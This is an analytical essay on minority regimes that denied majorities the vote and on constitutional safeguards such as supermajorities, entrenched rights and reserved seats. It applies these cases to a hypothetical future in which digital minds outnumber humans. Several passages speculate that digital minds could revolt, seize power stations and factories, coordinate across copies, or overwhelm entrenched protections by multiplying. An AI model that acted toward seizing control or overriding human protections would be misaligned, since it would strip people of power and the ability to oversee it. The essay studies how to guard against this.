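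South Africa, Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), Mississippi, Liberia and Zanzibar all had governments that kept a majority, or a group close to one, from turning its numbers into political power. These governments gravely wronged the people they excluded. Their history is also evidence of how long denying others the vote protects those who deny it, and what happens to them afterwards.

### How they kept control

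After the Civil War, federal officials took over voter registration in Mississippi. The Marshall Project (2024) reports that more than 79,000 Black men had registered by the autumn of 1867. By the following year, nearly 97% of those eligible had registered. The state had a Black majority when it wrote its 1890 constitution, whose voting rules never mentioned race. Voters had to pay a $2 poll tax, have lived in the state for two years, and be able to read any section of the constitution or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State. The official who judged the interpretation could fail anyone. Everyone also had to register again, and afterwards fewer than 9,000 of 147,000 eligible Black Mississippians were on the rolls, according to State of Elections (2015), a blog on election law.

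James Vardaman, a state representative who later became governor, openly said that the 1890 convention had met only to eliminate Black people from politics, according to The Marshall Project. But the constitution was only partly responsible for the collapse in registration. The economists Bertocchi and Dimico (2012), in *De Jure and de Facto Determinants of Power*, studied county registration figures from 1896 and found that the legal restrictions reduced Black registration, but that disfranchisement had begun well before 1890 and was more intense where a Black majority threatened white elites' power. White Mississippians had already driven many Black voters away by intimidation, and the constitution entrenched their exclusion.

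Rhodesia's early voting rules were also colour-blind on paper, but they required an annual salary of £100 and the ability to write 50 words from dictation, which very few Africans could satisfy. By the 1960s about 220,000 Europeans lived among 3.83 million Africans, and the constitution gave the Europeans 50 of the 65 seats in the legislature. Wengraf notes in *Southern Rhodesia* that the remaining 15 were too few to block a constitutional amendment, which needed a two-thirds majority. For changes to certain African rights, the 1961 constitution also required separate approval from each of the four main racial communities. The white government dropped this requirement in 1965 when it declared independence from Britain, which had refused to grant independence without progress towards majority rule.

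The International Commission of Jurists' *Racial Discrimination and Repression in Southern Rhodesia* (1976) describes how the government then restricted the African vote. In 1967 the government made everyone register again, as Mississippi had done, and the number of African voters fell from 12,729 to 5,925, partly because of a boycott. A new constitution in 1969 put the races on separate rolls and gave Africans 16 of 66 seats. Only eight of these were filled by popular vote, and in 1970 the eight winners received 2,279 votes in total. Africans could gain seats as they paid a larger share of income tax, but they could never have more seats than Europeans.

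South Africa moved from a qualified franchise to open exclusion. When four colonies united in 1910, the Cape kept its rule that a man of any race could vote if he passed a literacy test and had enough property or wages. About one in seven of its voters was African or Coloured, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry. Parliament, which only whites could enter, diluted their votes by enfranchising white women in 1930 and exempting white men from the tests in 1931. It moved the Cape's African voters to a separate roll in 1936 and abolished the few seats they elected in 1960. Parliament removed Coloured voters from the common roll in 1956, after the government had enlarged the Senate to get the majority it needed. The government later made Black South Africans citizens of supposedly independent homelands.

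White South Africans heard other proposals. *Molteno Report Vol 1*, which the Molteno Commission wrote for the small Progressive Party in 1960, recommended letting "responsible" people of every race vote on a common roll and using the constitution to protect each racial group from domination. The party won one seat at the next election.

Liberia's rulers were Black. They descended mostly from free and formerly enslaved African Americans who had settled on the coast from 1822. They never made up more than 5% of the population, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *Executive Summary*. The 1847 constitution, as printed in The New Dawn's *Historical Perspective*, gave the vote to male citizens aged 21 or over who owned real estate. Indigenous people could qualify only after living by the "habits of civilized life" for at least three years, according to *Liberian Constitution of 1847*.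 From 1883 a small circle of settler families governed through one party, the True Whigs.

Zanzibar differs from the other cases because most adults could vote by the time its government fell. Its population included about 230,000 Africans, 50,000 Arabs and 20,000 Asians. In the election of July 1963, the main African party won over 54% of the vote but only 13 of 31 seats, because its supporters were concentrated in a few constituencies. An Arab-dominated party and its allies won the rest (Speller, 2007, *An African Cuba?*). These allies were largely Shirazi, an African group on the island of Pemba. Rey's *The Revolution in Zanzibar* explains that Arab and Shirazi landlords there had interests in common. The government therefore had real African support, though not from a majority.

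| Place | Ruling group's share of population | Main legal instruments | Duration | What ended it | The former rulers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 21% in 1911, about 13% by 1991 | Racial franchise, separate rolls, homelands | 84 years (1910–1994) | Unrest, sanctions, negotiation | Kept most of their property; joined the first elected government |
| Rhodesia | About 5% | Income and education tests, separate rolls, fixed seats | 57 years of self-government, the last 14 after declaring independence | Guerrilla war, sanctions, negotiation | About half left within a few years; most white farmers lost their land after 2000 |
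| Mississippi | 42% in 1890, a majority by 1940 | Poll tax, literacy and "understanding" tests | 75 years (1890–1965) | Protest and federal law | Stayed, and still win statewide elections |
| Liberia | Under 5% | Property and "civilisation" tests, one-party rule | 133 years (1847–1980) | Army coup | Soldiers shot 13 officials; many families fled |
| Zanzibar | About 17% | Constituency boundaries | 33 days after independence, following long dominance under British protection | Armed uprising | Thousands died; many others fled or lost their property |

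### Why they fell

Ruling without consent became harder the longer it went on. Rhodesia declared six three-month states of emergency in the ten years before 1965, and was under one continuously from 1965. Workers who went on strike in essential services, which included food distribution and transport, could face life imprisonment or death. These measures did not prevent a guerrilla war that killed at least 20,000 people. By 1979 the government was calling up white men in their fifties, which took them away from the farms and businesses that paid for the war. More whites had left than arrived in every year since 1976.

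A small ruling group also has to employ members of the excluded group to control the rest. Liberia's army began as a force for controlling the interior, and most of its ordinary soldiers were indigenous. On 12 April 1980, seventeen of them led an attack on the presidential mansion and killed President William Tolbert. Zanzibar's government tried to remove this danger by dismissing police officers who came from the African mainland, but to save money it did not pay for them to go home. Hunter's *Zanzibar Revisited*, a study for the US Central Intelligence Agency, traces the revolution to a party gathering on 11 January 1964, where a rumour spread that the government was about to arrest African leaders. Former policemen who knew where the weapons were kept urged the crowd to attack at once. About 800 poorly armed rebels then captured the police stations and armouries, and the sultan escaped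 on his yacht.

These governments depended on the labour of the people they feared, so they could not expel them. Settlers in Rhodesia had deliberately created this dependence with a hut tax that pushed Africans into paid work on white farms and mines. By 1904 the tax could cost a labourer up to three months' earnings. Africans could later resist by withholding their labour. When about 540 bus drivers went on strike in 1972, the government had to use army drivers to end the strike, and it sent 65 trade union leaders to detention camps. In South Africa, large strikes in 1973 persuaded the government to legalise Black trade unions in 1979, and those unions became some of its most effective opponents.

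Outside powers often determined when minority rule ended. White rule in Mississippi returned as federal protection for Black voters weakened, and ended after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended literacy tests and sent federal officials to register voters. About 7% of Black adults in the state were registered before the Act, and about 60% were two years later. Rhodesia lost a friendly neighbour when Portugal gave up Mozambique in 1975, and South Africa then pressed it to negotiate a settlement. Foreign banks stopped renewing their loans to South Africa in 1985. Zanzibar's government asked Britain for a battalion two months before the revolution, and Britain refused.

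The rulers responded to pressure in different ways. South African business leaders flew to Zambia in 1985 to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the main Black liberation movement, while their government still banned it. In a 1992 referendum, 69% of white voters supported continuing negotiations. By then many of them thought they could live under majority rule, and the settlement supported that view by protecting property, promising civil servants their jobs for a time and offering amnesty for political crimes. Still, political conflict killed about 14,000 people during the transition, between 1990 and 1994.

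Rhodesia's whites also negotiated and received reserved seats for a period, but their land was safe only as long as the new government chose to respect their ownership. Liberia and Zanzibar had no negotiated settlement. Barranger (2021), in *History References*, quotes the Liberian truth commission's conclusion that the country's conflict originated in the founding of the state. Liberia's coup led to a decade of dictatorship and then to civil wars that killed perhaps 250,000 people, most of whom had never belonged to the ruling group.

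Former rulers fared much better where they had negotiated, but negotiation may not be the only reason. White South Africans had something to offer because they still controlled an army and an economy that their successors needed. Mississippi's whites had even less to fear because so many Black residents had moved north that whites were a majority again well before 1965.

### Giving up the vote to prevent a revolt

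*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that a ruling group may have reason to share the vote with people who are likely to tax it, even if bribing them looks cheaper. A bribe may fail because the people receiving it know it will stop once the threat of revolt passes. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets them keep taxing the ruling group themselves.

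Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In some years the poor are organised well enough to revolt, and in others they are not. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital. In a dangerous year the elite can respond by paying the poor or by giving them the vote. Let y be a poor person's yearly income, T the largest yearly transfer that taxing the rich can provide, and R the yearly income that a poor person would have after a revolt. T has a ceiling because people stop producing taxable goods if taxes rise too far. Let q be the probability that any given year is dangerous, and β the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. In this simplified notation, payments without the vote can prevent a revolt only if

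y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)] ≥ R

The term in square brackets is the discount that the poor apply to the elite's promise. They receive T this year, but only with probability q in each later year. With the vote they receive T every year, so democracy gives them y + T.

Suppose that y is $10,000, T is $6,000, R is $13,000 and β is 0.9. If one year in five is dangerous, the elite's best promise is worth $11,680 a year to a poor person. That is less than R, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth $16,000. If three years in five are dangerous, the promise is worth $13,840 and the elite can keep power by paying. The promise is enough to prevent a revolt once more than about 44% of years are dangerous. A permanently well-organised majority is therefore less likely to gain the vote than one that is dangerous only occasionally, because the elite can never safely stop paying it. Acemoglu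 and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

Their evidence comes mainly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The British prime minister Earl Grey, introducing electoral reform in 1831, said he wanted to prevent the necessity of revolution. They consider whether parties widened the franchise to win elections rather than to prevent revolution, and reply that the Conservatives lost in 1868, immediately after widening it. But the Conservatives may have hoped to win and failed, as they partly concede. Later work also weakens the assumption that new voters will redistribute wealth. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality after tax.

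Liberia only partly fits the model. In April 1979 police fired on people protesting against a planned rise in the price of rice, and more than 40 people died in the riots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind Liberia's sudden upheaval* reports that Tolbert then allowed an opposition party to register. The legislature had banned it again by the end of March 1980, according to *1980 in Liberia*, and the coup came within weeks. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Background on Liberia and the Conflict* says the government had also used the old property rule to stop poor and landless people from voting. Liberians therefore had good reason to think that any concession would be temporary. In the model, an elite foresees this distrust and extends the vote in time, but Tolbert's government did not. It may have misjudged the danger, which came from a few soldiers rather than the crowds it had been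 watching.

South Africa extended the vote under pressure, but its first concessions were partial. They included a parliament with chambers for whites, Coloured people and Indians but none for the Black majority. In the model, enfranchising some of the excluded works as a promise only if the new voters can outvote the elite. Consistent with this, unrest worsened after the parliament opened in 1984. But from then on protest was almost continuous and the unions were strong. In the model, those conditions make promises of payments to the excluded more credible and extending the vote less necessary. South Africa's extreme inequality could explain why it still extended the vote, because inequality raises the value of revolt and so the level of organisation at which payments suffice. A simpler explanation is that Black South Africans wanted to be citizens, and no transfer would have satisfied them.

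The timing also fits the model poorly. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, after the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had weakened the ANC's foreign backers. He seems to have acted partly because the threat had become easier to manage. The model also omits what white South Africans most wanted, a promise from the majority not to use its votes to ruin them.

### Where digital minds would differ

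Some of the pressures that ended these regimes would also apply to humans who refused digital minds the vote. If digital minds did most of the work, humans would depend on them more than white Rhodesians ever depended on African labour. Humans would probably need digital minds to monitor other digital minds, and so would face the problem that Liberia's rulers had with their army. Humans would disagree among themselves about enfranchising digital minds. A party that expected their support would have a reason to propose it, as would companies that hoped to control their votes.

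The comparison also fails in other ways, some of which favour the human rulers. Humans would create the digital minds they excluded, so they could decide to create fewer. This advantage might be smaller than it looks. Planters brought enslaved people to Mississippi for their labour, and by 1890 the descendants of those people outnumbered whites. Each planter gained from buying more workers, while the political consequences fell on all whites later. A company deciding whether to run another million digital workers would be in much the same position.

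Rulers could also design digital minds to be content with their position, which white governments in southern Africa could not do with their subjects. If developers could do this reliably, the threat of revolt would disappear, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model an elite that faces no threat makes no concessions. Humans might then be able to refuse digital minds the vote indefinitely. Digital minds would also receive only what humans chose to give them, which is close to what Bradley and Saad object to in the story of Emma.

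If the design failed, however, it could fail in every copy at once. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor act together, but admit that each person may hold back for fear that others will not join in. This fear protected many minority regimes. Copies of one mind would have much less of it, since each could predict fairly well what the rest would do.

Rapid growth in the digital population would leave humans little time to adjust. White South Africans took about eighty years to fall from 21% of the population to 13%. If the digital population doubled every year and the human one stayed the same size, humans would make the same fall in ten months. They would go from half of the total population to 5%, the white share of Rhodesia's population, in a little over four years. A settlement that looked generous when negotiations began might be obsolete before the two sides signed it.

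Digital minds might also be more capable than the people who excluded them. Tests of literacy, education and property worked in Mississippi and Rhodesia because the rulers had kept good schools and land for themselves. A copy of an educated mind would pass a literacy or education test as soon as it was created, and a harder test would exclude more humans than digital minds. Under a rule like Rhodesia's, which tied seats to income tax, digital minds would quickly gain as many seats as humans if they earned most of the income. A human minority that wanted to keep control would therefore have to exclude digital minds explicitly for being digital.

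Greater ability would also make a revolt more dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson find that if the poor could take over the economy with little damage, even democracy might not give them enough to prevent a revolution. Digital minds that already ran the power stations and factories might lose very little by seizing them.

Humans also could not count on taking the vote back if they regretted granting it. Mississippi shows that an elite can sometimes withdraw the franchise after extending it, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume is impossible. But white Mississippians succeeded because they had more weapons, land and money than the new voters, and because the federal government let them. Humans would need a similar advantage over a population that was growing far faster than their own.

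### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

The end of all five regimes is weak evidence that exclusion must fail, because historians remember them partly for their dramatic endings and the cases are not independent. Four, including Mississippi's, ended between 1964 and 1980, when European empires were breaking up and foreign governments had become hostile to minority rule. South Africa's lasted until 1994. Most had survived for generations while outside powers tolerated them. Sparta controlled a much larger population of helots, who farmed its land in near-slavery, for about three centuries. If every powerful state refused digital minds the vote, no outside government would be pressing for change.

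Other exclusions ended without harming those who had imposed them. Women are about half of any population, and men in most democracies gave them the vote without a revolution and kept their own rights and property. Acemoglu and Robinson think changing social values explain this better than fear of revolution does, because votes for women had little effect on the division of wealth between rich and poor. Men and women also live in the same families. Votes for digital minds could greatly affect the division of wealth, so the example of women's suffrage gives less reason for optimism about them.

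Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may be a closer parallel than any of the five. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population, and the rest are foreign workers, who cannot vote and rarely become citizens. This arrangement has lasted since both countries became independent in 1971. Their governments decide how many workers to admit and on what terms, as humans could with digital minds, and can deport those who cause trouble. But both countries are monarchies in which citizens have little electoral power to protect, and most of the workers chose to come and have another country to return to. A digital mind whose permission to stay had expired might have no other computers to run on, so removing it could mean switching it off.

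## Entrenched human rights and supermajority rules

Humans could grant digital minds the vote but establish a few protections that an ordinary majority could not remove. Bostrom and Shulman argue that these protections would have to be exceptionally stable. If wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. In a society whose members think a hundred times faster than humans, an upheaval that used to come once a century might come once a year.

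### Ways to entrench a rule

The most common way to entrench a right is to set a higher voting threshold for changing it. The threshold may apply to legislators, to voters in a referendum or to regions, as when American states ratify constitutional amendments. It protects the right only if it also covers the amendment procedure, because a majority could otherwise lower the threshold and then remove the right.

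Some constitutions also delay amendments. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so that voters can vote out the legislators who proposed it. This works when the electorate stays much the same from one election to the next. A digital population that doubled every year would grow sixteen-fold in a four-year term, so a delay could help digital minds more than humans.

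Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, goes further by forbidding any majority to abolish the federal system or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Basic Law's drafters remembered 1933, when Hitler's government obtained a two-thirds majority for the law that let it ignore the constitution. But under Article 146, the Basic Law itself lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

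India's constitution has no such clause, so its Supreme Court inferred one. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the judges held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's basic structure. Parliament tried in 1976 to stop courts from reviewing amendments, and the court struck that down in 1980. Judges with this power can protect things that the drafters never thought to list, but they can also leave out rights that the drafters did list. The head of a Hindu monastery brought the 1973 case to challenge land reform, yet the judge whose opinion decided it did not count property as part of the basic structure. In 1978 Parliament removed property from the list of fundamental rights.

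### Drafting the protections

Humans would most want to protect their lives, their property, a basic standard of living and perhaps a share of all resources. A constitution would need to define each of these protections in more detail than existing ones do.

A right to life usually stops the state from killing people. It would not stop a digital majority from letting the air, water or climate become unfit for humans, since digital minds don't need them in the form humans do. To prevent that, an entrenched clause would have to set physical limits, such as a temperature range and a minimum area of farmland. It would also have to define "human", including whether someone who replaces half their brain with electronics still counts.

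The main gap in property protection is taxation. A useful clause would cap the total tax on human wealth, treat rules that make property worthless as takings, and fix compensation in real terms so that inflation could not wipe it out. Judges might still weaken the cap. In 1995 Germany's Constitutional Court suggested that the state should take no more than about half of the yield from a person's wealth, but in 2006 it declined to regard this as a general limit.

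A guarantee of subsistence would have to specify goods as well as an amount of money. Governments normally raise benefits in line with a consumer price index. If digital minds did most of the buying, that index would mainly follow the price of computing and electricity. It could fall while food became more expensive, and a payment linked to it would shrink just as humans needed more. The guarantee would therefore need an index based on the prices of what humans buy. It would also have to give the payment first claim on public revenue.

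Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everyone should have access to an extremely good life, that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and that present-day humanity should together control a significant fraction, such as 10%. They think the case for each minimum is plausible but weaker as the demands grow. A quadrillionth each for about 8.2 billion people comes to less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total, far below 10%. A clause guaranteeing such shares would have to specify when to measure the total, whether resources in space count before anyone reaches them, and whether people may sell their shares. If sales are allowed, a few bad bargains could leave the sellers' descendants with nothing.

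Drafters would also have to decide whether digital minds hold the same rights. Wright argues in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* that a conscious being is entitled to constitutional rights only if it also has objective interests, which it may not know about, and interests it has adopted as its own. Many digital minds could meet that test. If they shared the right to life, a digital majority would have a reason to keep it. Sharing a right to subsistence, however, would bring back the problem of a basic income that shrinks as recipients multiply.

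### Why fixed thresholds fail

Let q be the share of votes that an amendment needs. Humans make up 1/(1 + r) of voters and digital minds make up the rest, r/(1 + r). If every digital voter supports an amendment and every human opposes it, it passes once

r/(1 + r) ≥ q, which is the same as r ≥ q/(1 − q)

A two-thirds rule therefore protects humans only while there are fewer than two digital voters for each human. The table assumes that the digital population doubles every year and the human population stays constant. Its last column shows the ratio at which the rule fails if digital voters split 80 to 20 in favour of the amendment.

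| Share of votes needed | Fails at r = | Human share of voters at that point | Years after crossover | Fails at r =, with an 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2 | 33% | 1.0 | 5 |
| Three-quarters | 3 | 25% | 1.6 | 15 |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 3.2 | Never |
| 99% | 99 | 1% | 6.6 | Never |

Higher thresholds would only briefly delay a unanimous digital electorate. If digital voters double every year, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% adds less than three and a half years, and raising it to 99.9% adds about as much again. If they double every six months, these delays halve.

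Disagreement among digital voters helps far more. A threshold of q can block an amendment at any ratio of digital to human voters if more than 1 − q of the digital voters always side with humans. Under a 90% rule, humans therefore need only a little over a tenth of digital voters as permanent allies. But anyone who wants the amendment can create more digital voters who support it, which shrinks the allies' share of the electorate.

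Supermajority rules would probably fail sooner than the table suggests. If 65% of humans and all digital minds voted, a two-thirds rule would fail at r = 1.3, less than five months after crossover. If legislators cast the deciding votes, the outcome also depends on how they are elected. Digital voters spread evenly over single-member districts would win every seat soon after r passed 1, and could then meet any supermajority threshold.

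Humans would also have to act early. Adding a protection without digital support requires the same share q, which humans have only while r is at or below (1 − q)/q. With a two-thirds rule and yearly doubling, they lose that share a year before crossover. For the next two years neither group can amend the constitution without help from the other, and after that digital voters can do it alone.

A legislature could make the amendment threshold rise with the digital share of voters. To keep working, the threshold would always have to exceed that share, so every amendment would need some human votes, which amounts to a human veto. If the digital electorate grows without limit and votes together, only a rule that does not depend on how many voters each group has can last, such as an unamendable clause, a group veto or a requirement that each affected person consent.

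### South Africa's coloured-vote crisis

A majority that lacks the votes to meet a supermajority requirement may still get around it by changing the body that votes. This happened in South Africa between 1951 and 1956, when the government removed about 40,000 Coloured voters in the Cape from the common electoral roll.

The British Parliament had tried to protect them in the South Africa Act of 1909, the new country's constitution. Section 35 barred any law that disqualified Cape voters solely because of race or colour, unless two-thirds of all members of both houses approved it in a joint sitting. Section 152, which appears in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 August 1909 vol 9 cc1650-1* (1909), required the same majority to change section 35 or section 152 itself, which closed the most obvious loophole of first repealing the two-thirds rule by a simple majority.

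British MPs disagreed about how well the two-thirds rule would protect voting rights, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 19 August 1909 vol 9 cc1615-41* (1909). The Attorney-General, William Robson, called it a most useful safeguard. Ramsay MacDonald, a future prime minister, called it "no safeguard at all". He argued that members from the other three provinces could be expected to vote for disfranchisement, so its supporters needed to win over only nine members from the Cape. He also quoted the South African general Jan Smuts as saying that the rule was perhaps no check. Another MP, Gilbert Parker, said history showed that "the franchise once given is never taken away". He cited the United States, although Mississippi had by then kept most of its Black citizens off the voter rolls for nearly twenty years.

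MacDonald's prediction came true in 1936, when Parliament met the two-thirds requirement and removed the Cape's African voters from the common roll. Coloured voters stayed on it. The National Party, which came to power in 1948 promising apartheid, wanted to remove them too, partly because they could swing several Cape seats to the opposition.

The government did not have a two-thirds majority, so in 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by a simple majority in each house. Its lawyers argued that South Africa's Parliament had become fully sovereign in 1931 and could repeal any law in the ordinary way. Four voters sued, and on 20 March 1952 all five judges of the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, held that the Act was invalid. They ruled that Parliament was sovereign but could legislate on this subject only through the procedure in section 152. The government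 had also argued that a separate roll would give Coloured voters better representation. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres replied that taking someone's property is not excused by offering something of equal value.

The prime minister, D. F. Malan, rejected the ruling the same day, objecting that "an appointed judicial authority" was overriding the elected representatives of the people (liberalism.co.za, *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*). Parliament then passed a law making itself a court, the High Court of Parliament, with power to overturn constitutional rulings. The opposition boycotted it, and in August 1952 the remaining members reversed the judgment. In November the Appellate Division struck down this law as well, because the new court was only Parliament under another name. The five judges wrote separate opinions, but according to McWhinney's *Court Versus Legislature in the Union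 of South Africa*, they all assumed that courts could strike down voting laws that Parliament had passed by the wrong procedure.

The government temporarily gave way, and Coloured voters voted on the common roll in the 1953 election. Malan won a larger majority and tried to reach a two-thirds majority by persuasion. In September 1953 he fell 16 votes short, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Cape Voting Bill* (1953). Another attempt failed in 1954, and Malan retired.

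His successor, J. G. Strijdom, changed the number of legislators instead. The South Africa Act had fixed the Senate's composition for only ten years. The extracts in *Edward VII* show that Parliament could then decide how to constitute it. The size of the Appellate Division was not entrenched either. In 1955 Parliament raised the number of judges in constitutional cases from five to eleven and enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89. It also replaced proportional representation in Senate elections with a system that gave all of a province's seats to its majority party, as Uys explains in *The Senate Farce*.

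None of this needed a special majority. The lower house voted 91 to 61, according to Time, and *Senate Bill Passed* (Press, 1955) reports that the Senate approved its own enlargement by 24 to 15. *Upper House in Africa*, a newspaper report of May 1955, counted 94 government members in the lower house and 30 in the Senate. That gave the government 124 of 207 votes in a joint sitting, 14 short of the two-thirds it needed. With the new Senate it had 171 of 248, five more than it needed.

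A joint sitting in February 1956 rejected an opposition amendment by 170 votes to 65, according to the press agency report *Mixed-Blood Voters*, and went on to validate the 1951 Act and repeal the protection in section 35. Two Coloured voters challenged the whole scheme, and in November the Appellate Division ruled against them by ten to one. According to that year's survey by the South African Institute of Race Relations (SAIRR), the Chief Justice held that enlarging the Senate had not in itself affected anyone's vote, and that Parliament had followed the correct procedure in passing the law that did. Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, considered the plan as a whole and held that a Senate created solely to supply a two-thirds majority was not a house of Parliament in the sense that section 152 required.

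The six extra judges were probably unnecessary, because Centlivres, who had written the 1952 judgment, was in the majority. Coloured voters in the Cape then elected four white representatives on a separate roll, and lost that representation in 1970.

Entrenchment had delayed the government for five years. Strijdom overcame it by adding 41 senators, without having to change anybody's mind, and a digital majority could do the same by adding voters. To prevent this, a constitution would have to entrench the legislature's size and method of election, the rules for counting and registering voters, and the courts. Germany did part of this in December 2024, when it wrote the size of its Constitutional Court and the judges' terms of office into the Basic Law. Previously, an ordinary majority could change both.

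### Who would enforce the rights

Malan's government denounced the judges but obeyed them, and it had practical reasons to. If it had held the 1953 election on separate rolls, ministers and the courts would have given registration officers conflicting orders. Judges might then have annulled the result in the Cape, leaving it unclear who had been elected. A government whose voters, officials and police were nearly all digital might worry less about defying a court that was protecting humans.

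The judges could also be digital, which need not make them partial. Toon van den Heever, one of the five judges who ruled against Malan, had been a legal adviser to an earlier National Party government, yet he became the sharpest critic of Malan's manoeuvres. A digital judge might be equally stubborn about the law but, unlike van den Heever, could be copied or have its opinions rewritten. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind until one revealed a psychological weakness, then exploit it in every other copy. A court staffed by copies of one judge could therefore be compromised all at once. It would be safer to appoint judges from several makers, keep their files offline and ban running copies of them.

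Humans could reserve some or all judgeships for themselves, but human courts are slow. The first South African ruling came nine months after the Act became law. A digital population that doubled yearly would grow by nearly 70% in that time. A government could also seize property and spend the proceeds before the court ruled, leaving it nothing to restore. A constitution could reduce this danger by automatically suspending a law until the court ruled, if someone plausibly challenged it as a breach of an entrenched right.

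Judges can also change what a right means without changing its words. After the government had enlarged the Appellate Division, the court considered a law that let ministers reserve areas for particular races. The law did not say that ministers could treat the races unequally, but the court held that Parliament must have meant to allow it, because it had embarked on a "colossal social experiment". A digital court could likewise decide that "subsistence" meant the cheapest life available, which might be life as an upload.

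Entrenched rights also depend on whoever enforces court judgments. Bostrom and Shulman argue that several groups in society should jointly control automated police and military forces. If humans were one of these groups, a government would need their agreement to use such forces to confiscate human property. This arrangement would also have to be entrenched, or the majority could appoint new supervisors, much as Strijdom appointed new senators. Bostrom and Shulman also imagine digital minds engineered to enforce a constitution, a safeguard that would depend on how those minds were designed.

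An outside power might guarantee entrenched rights. In 1909 Britain could still veto South African laws, but MacDonald warned that a two-thirds vote would make ministers in London less willing to do so, because the special procedure would seem to have settled the matter. Britain did not stop South Africa from disfranchising African voters in 1936 or Coloured voters in 1956. A foreign government would be even less likely to protect humans if most of its own voters were digital minds.

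### The price of rigidity

Constitutions have entrenched injustice as well as rights. The US Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. In 1861 Congress proposed an amendment to permanently shield slavery from federal interference, but too few states ratified it. Humans who entrenched protections against digital minds would risk a similar mistake, because they would be writing before anyone knew much about what digital minds need or how badly they can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific and permanent choices early, and are especially wary of changes that could remove people's will to reverse them.

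A fixed share of resources would also become harder to defend as the digital population grew. If humans kept 10% of everything, each human would have as much as each digital mind when r was 9, but more than a thousand times as much when r reached 9,999. The human share of the population could fall even faster if many people uploaded themselves or had few children, and a small group might then be able to veto any redistribution. Guaranteeing resources to each person rather than to humanity as a whole would avoid this, as long as the guarantee did not rise without limit as the economy grew.

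A very high threshold lets a small minority block changes, whether its members are humans or digital minds. At crossover in the United States, a 99% rule would let about 4.9 million voters block any change. Someone could manufacture that many for about $350 million at the lowest cost calculated earlier, $72 for a voter who exists for thirty days. Poland's parliament once gave every deputy a veto, and foreign powers bribed deputies to use it. Reformers abolished it in 1791, but by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the country.

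A majority that cannot amend a constitution may replace it. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen state legislatures to agree to any change. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. This broke the Articles' rules, but enough people preferred the new system for it to last. The more a rigid constitution obstructs a digital majority, the more reason that majority has to replace it.

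Entrenching only a few essentials, such as life, subsistence and a limit on taxation, would reduce these drawbacks. Humans could also let other protections expire after a set period unless voters renewed them. But if digital minds were the majority by then, they would decide whether to renew them. South Africa's ten-year guarantee for its Senate shows how much damage a majority can do once such a period ends.

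## Reserved seats and separate chambers for humans

A legislature could give humans power as a group through reserved seats, a chamber of their own or a veto. That power need not shrink as digital voters multiply, while supermajority rules fail because humans make up a smaller share of voters every year. But officials would have to keep a separate register of human voters, and the effect of these safeguards would depend heavily on who was on it.

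### Three designs

The simplest design reserves a fixed share of the seats in one chamber for humans. Suppose humans elect 40 of its 100 members and digital voters elect the other 60. An ordinary bill needs 51 votes and a constitutional amendment needs 67.

Alternatively, humans could elect one chamber and digital minds another, each with 100 members. A bill would become law only if a majority in each chamber supported it.

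Under a limited veto, all voters elect a single chamber of 100 members on equal terms, with seats in proportion to votes, and humans also elect a small council. Only bills on listed subjects, such as property taxes and electoral law, need the council's consent.

The table assumes that each group votes as a bloc.

| Design | Digital voters per human (r) | Digital members humans need to pass a bill | What humans can block alone |
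|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 seats | 1, 10 or 1,000 | 11 of 60 | Constitutional amendments |
| Two chambers | 1, 10 or 1,000 | 51 of 100 | Everything |
| Limited veto | 1 | 1 of 50 | Everything |
| Limited veto | 10 | 42 of 91 | Listed subjects |
| Limited veto | 1,000 | 51 of 100 | Listed subjects |

Humans can't pass laws alone under any of these designs, so if they wanted a limit on copying, they would have to enact it before digital minds took their seats. With two chambers they could then block its repeal, but with 40 seats they could do so only if the limit was in the constitution.

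A fixed 40 reserved seats could give humans fewer than an equal vote would, since they would win about 50 when r is 1. Forty should therefore be a minimum. Humans would need half the chamber to block ordinary laws with seats alone, and one more seat would let them govern without any digital support, as the minority regimes did.

A human chamber keeps its full veto however large r becomes, but the veto gets harder to justify as r grows. If the chamber is elected from single-member districts, a party can win just over half the seats with little more than a quarter of the human vote. At r = 1,000, a quarter of human voters is about one in 4,000 of all voters, and that group could block any bill the rest of the country wanted.

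### One bill under each design

Suppose the government proposes an annual 5% tax on the value of all land, to pay for power stations that supply data centres. Digital voters own little land and use a lot of electricity. Every digital member supports the bill and every human member opposes it.

With 40 reserved seats, the bill passes by 60 votes to 40 at any value of r. Humans could defeat it by persuading ten digital members, since a tied vote fails.

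With two chambers, the bill fails at any value of r. The digital chamber might then refuse to pass the health budget until humans gave way, and the two sides might settle on a 2% tax that exempted farmland. If last year's budget continued automatically during the standoff, humans could hold out, but if public spending stopped, whichever group relied on it more would probably give in first.

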